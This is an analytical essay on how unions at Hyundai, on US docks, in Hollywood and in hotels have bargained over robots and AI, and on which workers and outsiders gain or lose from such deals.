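A change in Korean law in March 2026 strengthened the union's position. Courts had generally treated decisions such as restructuring as the employer's own, so a strike against one could be unlawful, and the company could sue the strikers for its losses. The new law makes it lawful to bargain and strike over management decisions that significantly affect working conditions, and it limits the damages employers can claim. It is known as the yellow envelope law because supporters of one group of strikers once sent them money in yellow envelopes to help pay such damages.

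If Hyundai decided to install 100 Atlas robots at its main plant in Ulsan, the union could now demand negotiations and strike if they failed. Hyundai wouldn't have to agree, and could install the robots anyway if it was willing to endure a strike. The law gives workers a right to bargain but not a veto. It is still clearer and broader than the American duty to bargain.

The Korea Times (2026) reports that the leader of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, to which the Hyundai union belongs, wants the law to recognize a union right to approve or veto important uses of AI. Meanwhile, the union is drafting model contract clauses that would require firms to give advance notice, assess the effects on jobs jointly with the union, and disclose the data and algorithms behind any personnel decisions made with AI.

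The new law also widens the definition of an employer, so a company that controls the working conditions of a contractor's staff may have to bargain with them too. The Hyundai union asked the company to discuss subcontracted workers, but the company refused because those workers weren't a party to the talks. By early June, a regional labour commission had held two hearings on whether Hyundai counted as their employer but had not reached a decision. Robots could replace subcontracted workers as easily as union members, and dismissing a contractor is usually simpler than dismissing staff.

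### What 60 hours of strikes won

On 24 June, 86.65% of the union's members voted to authorise a strike. The first stoppage, on 13 July, lasted two hours per shift. The union then extended the stoppages to four hours, and on 21 August it held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for a total of 60 hours, and because there are two shifts, the production lines stopped for 120 hours.

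Robots probably made the 2026 dispute at Hyundai Motor harder to settle, but the union had also gone on strike the year before and might well have done so again without them. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, overstates their role by treating them as the cause. On 6 July, Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that the two sides were close to an accord on consulting the union about AI, batteries and factory operations. A day later, 양 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*, named the retirement age and new hiring as the points on which they were stuck. According to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, robots were still one of the main obstacles to a deal.

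Hyundai Motor and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. They agreed that new technology such as robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) was unavoidable if the company was to survive. According to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026), they will also share progress transparently and respond jointly. The reported terms don't give the union a right to refuse a robot or set out what happens if the two sides disagree. On paper, the union gave up the principle it had announced in January and got information and a vague promise of cooperation.

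The union's practical influence may be greater than that. In *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*, Woo and Kim credit mainly the union's consent for Hyundai's introduction of a production method that was expected to need fewer workers. The union can also bring up robots again in later talks, and it now has a legal right to strike over them.

The union did better on pay. By early August, after 30 hours of strikes, Hyundai was offering an extra 89,000 won a month in base pay and a bonus of 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won. The final deal raised these to 100,000 won a month and a bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won. The union valued the package at about 40.8 million won per member, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). If a worker costs Hyundai 130 million won for a 2,000-hour year, that worker would lose at most 3.9 million won in pay over 60 unpaid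 hours.

Members ratified the deal on 31 August. *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor* (Choi, 2026) reports 19,183 votes for and 11,914 against, out of 39,638 members.

Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) interprets this as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got job security. It also reports that more than 2,000 production workers retire each year. At that rate, at least 4,000 would retire over two years, so even with the 500 hires, Hyundai could reduce its permanent production workforce by 3,500 without dismissing anyone. The company may fill some of the gaps with retirees, whom it has rehired on temporary contracts since 2019.

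Most members have little reason to object to this. It instead hurts the people who would have taken the retirees' places. Marciniak cites research on German industry which found that robots displaced factory work but total local employment didn't fall comparably, partly because fewer young people entered manufacturing. A later retirement age, which the deal promises if the law changes, would keep existing workers in their jobs longer but delay openings for new ones.

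The strikes also hurt parts suppliers, which lost orders although their workers had no part in the dispute. Estimates of Hyundai's own losses differ. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts them at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, while Lee gives a figure of more than 1 trillion won. The higher figure is more believable because it works out at about 42 million won per vehicle, while the lower works out at 18 million, too little for Hyundai's average car. However, the Korea Times article also gives the union 400,000 members, ten times too many. Both figures measure lost sales rather than lost profits, and Hyundai can build some of the missing cars later.

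### A ban on the docks

American dockworkers already had what Hyundai's union was demanding. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its master contract, which expired in September 2024, banned fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning equipment that works without human interaction. Employers could introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and workforce protections.

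The ILA broke off talks in June 2024 over a gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that processed lorries without its members. Its president, Harold Daggett, demanded a ban on semi-automation as well as full automation. Pay was again at least as important as automation. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike, and three days later the employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years. The union went back to work and left automation for later talks.

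The dockworkers won so much so quickly because container ships have few other places to go. A carmaker can make up production lost to a strike by working weekends, but closing all the ports on a coast soon leaves ships waiting at sea and factories without parts. The dockworkers also had political support. A month before the presidential election, President Biden refused to use his legal power to suspend the strike. In December, after winning the election, Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation.

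The contract that followed runs until September 2030. It keeps the ban on full automation but allows semi-automated equipment under certain conditions, which reportedly include adding a union job for each new semi-automated crane. These cranes stack containers mostly on their own, and a person remotely controls the last part of the movement.

Suppose a crane costs $250,000 a year and does the work of three dockworkers who cost $150,000 each. It saves the employer $200,000. If a rule requires the employer to add one job for each crane, the crane still saves $50,000, so the employer will still buy it. A crane that does the work of only two dockworkers saves $50,000 without the rule and loses $100,000 with it. The rule therefore discourages employers from buying the cranes that save the least, much as a charge for displacing workers would. But the employer pays this charge as a salary, and if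 the added worker has little to do, the port wastes the time of someone who could be useful elsewhere. Severance pay would discourage the same purchases without that waste.

Employers say that restrictions on automation keep American ports slow, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. A McKinsey survey of the industry, reported in *The future of automated ports* (Chu et al., 2018), found that automation cut operating costs by 15–35% but lowered productivity by 7–15%. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the country's ten largest container ports all used some automation, with mixed effects.

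These findings weaken the argument that shippers lose a lot from the ban on fully automated equipment, because most shippers care more about speed than about the terminal's wage bill. The ban could still hurt them, since automation could reduce port charges by lowering operating costs, and robots may improve a good deal before the ban expires in 2030.

### Consent in Hollywood

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, mainly over pay from streaming and the use of AI. The writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118. Writers have little immediate power because studios can keep filming finished scripts, but actors can stop most filming at once. The contracts they won ran until May and June 2026.

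The writers' 2023 contract didn't forbid AI, but it removed some of the reasons to use it. Without those terms, a studio could have had a program write a first draft, then paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, text produced by AI didn't count as a writer's work or as source material. If an original script paid $100,000 and a rewrite $30,000, a writer who started from an AI draft would still be owed $100,000. Studios also had to tell writers when material came from AI, and couldn't require them to use AI. Writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed.

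This protected writers' pay rates but not the number of writers. A separate rule set a minimum number of writers for many television series, based on season length.

The actors' contract came closer to requiring individual consent than any other agreement discussed here. A studio that wanted to make a digital replica of an actor needed the actor's permission and had to describe how it would use the replica. If the actor took part in making the replica and the studio used it in the same film in place of five days of filming, the studio owed the actor five days' pay. Studios also couldn't use replicas of extras to avoid hiring the required minimum number of extras.

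The right to refuse to be copied protects actors less if they are easy to replace. A star can refuse and still get the part, but an extra who refuses may lose the work to someone who agrees. The domination argument applies here, because a right to refuse doesn't make people free if they can't risk using it. Requiring a minimum number of extras protects them better, since they can't be pressed one by one to waive the requirement.

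The contract was also weaker on characters that AI generates without copying a particular person. For those, a studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. An actor could refuse to be replicated but couldn't stop a studio from giving the role to a synthetic performer. About 78% of the actors who voted accepted the deal.

Camera operators, drivers, make-up artists and other film crew lost months of work because of the two strikes, but they had no vote on either contract. The contracts' rules on writing credits and replicas did not protect crew members' jobs.

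### Hotel workers and the right to bargain again

UNITE HERE, the main American union for hotel staff, has won considerable rights over technology, even though housekeepers seem to have less leverage than dockworkers, who control ports, or famous actors. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) summarises the union's own account in a sympathetic publication, so the successes may be better documented than the failures.

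Harrison describes a dispute over control of the work, which can matter even when nobody loses a job. Hotel housekeepers used to receive a paper list of rooms and choose their own order. Then hotels introduced an app that gave them one room at a time and moved VIP rooms to the front, so they had to push heavy carts back along corridors they had already cleaned. Workers in Las Vegas later collected their own data and won back the right to plan their rounds.

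In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 workers were about to expire, the union asked for a clause that would apply to any new technology, instead of bargaining over each device separately. Employers must give notice up to six months in advance, explain what the technology does and negotiate before using it. New jobs that the technology creates stay in the union, the employer pays for training, and displaced workers get severance pay and a right to be recalled. With these clauses, the union does not have to argue over whether American law would require bargaining.

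Workers had to strike to win these automation clauses, including for more than 100 days at Marriott hotels in seven cities. The clauses covered about a quarter of UNITE HERE's members by the end of 2019 and cover roughly two-thirds today. Striking together gave workers leverage because hotels can easily replace one housekeeper but struggle to replace the staff of several large hotels at once, and guests need clean rooms during the strike.

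### Power doesn't follow the size of the loss

Bargaining favours the workers who can do the employer the most damage, and they aren't necessarily the ones with the most to lose. Suppose a port employs 50 crane operators and 500 office clerks, and new machines would cost each of them $40,000 a year. The clerks would lose $20 million a year in total and the operators $2 million. But if the operators can cost the port $1 million a day by stopping work, and the clerks only $20,000, the operators will probably get the better deal.

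Hyundai lost 2.3 trillion won in sales, or about 970,000 won for each hour that each member was on strike. That is some 15 times the roughly 65,000 won that an hour of a member's work costs the company. Claims adjusters have much less power. Customers pay their premiums in advance, so an insurer whose adjusters strike keeps the money for longer, though it may lose angry customers and get into trouble with regulators. At Allianz in Germany, software already settles half of pet insurance claims and would continue to do so during a strike.

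Automation therefore reduces workers' power to bargain over more automation. A union that waits until the software works may have little labor left to withhold. That is a good reason for Hyundai's union to raise the issue of humanoid robots two years before Hyundai plans to use the first one, and for UNITE HERE to insist on advance notice.

Workers' wishes may matter morally because automation can take away people's livelihoods, or because nobody should be at an employer's mercy. Either reason applies as much to claims processors as to dockworkers, but few private-sector workers in the United States have a union to negotiate for them. The terms that unions win are therefore a poor guide to what workers are owed.

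A defender of bargaining can answer that strong unions sometimes help workers outside them. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) reports that Kia's union, without striking, accepted a deal on the same day as Hyundai's and with the same rise in base pay. But Kia's workers are also well organised, so this doesn't show that the gains reach people without a union. *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the union at General Motors' Korean operations has asked for a joint say over AI and for a committee to oversee automation at suppliers. Such a committee might protect suppliers' workers, or it might mainly protect GM's own staff from losing work to a more automated supplier.

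The deals also affect people who took no part in them.

| Deal | Outsiders | Likely effect on them |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | Young jobseekers | Far fewer openings than retirements |
| Hyundai | Subcontracted workers | No place in the talks about robots |
| Hyundai | Workers at the Georgia plant | The first Atlases, without a promise from this deal |
| Docks | Importers and their customers | Higher port wages, and any savings lost because of the ban |
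| Hollywood | Performers without a union contract | No contractual right to consent to replicas or be paid for them |
| Hotels | Staff at non-union hotels | The same apps, possibly with no notice |

Weaker unions wouldn't help some of the people outside them. Non-union hotel staff lose nothing when UNITE HERE wins notice of automation for its members, and taking that right away would only return the decision to the employer. The remedy for non-union staff is to extend similar rights by law, as with German social plans, which don't depend on workers' ability to win a strike. But a deal can leave importers and jobseekers worse off, and more bargaining power for workers wouldn't help them.
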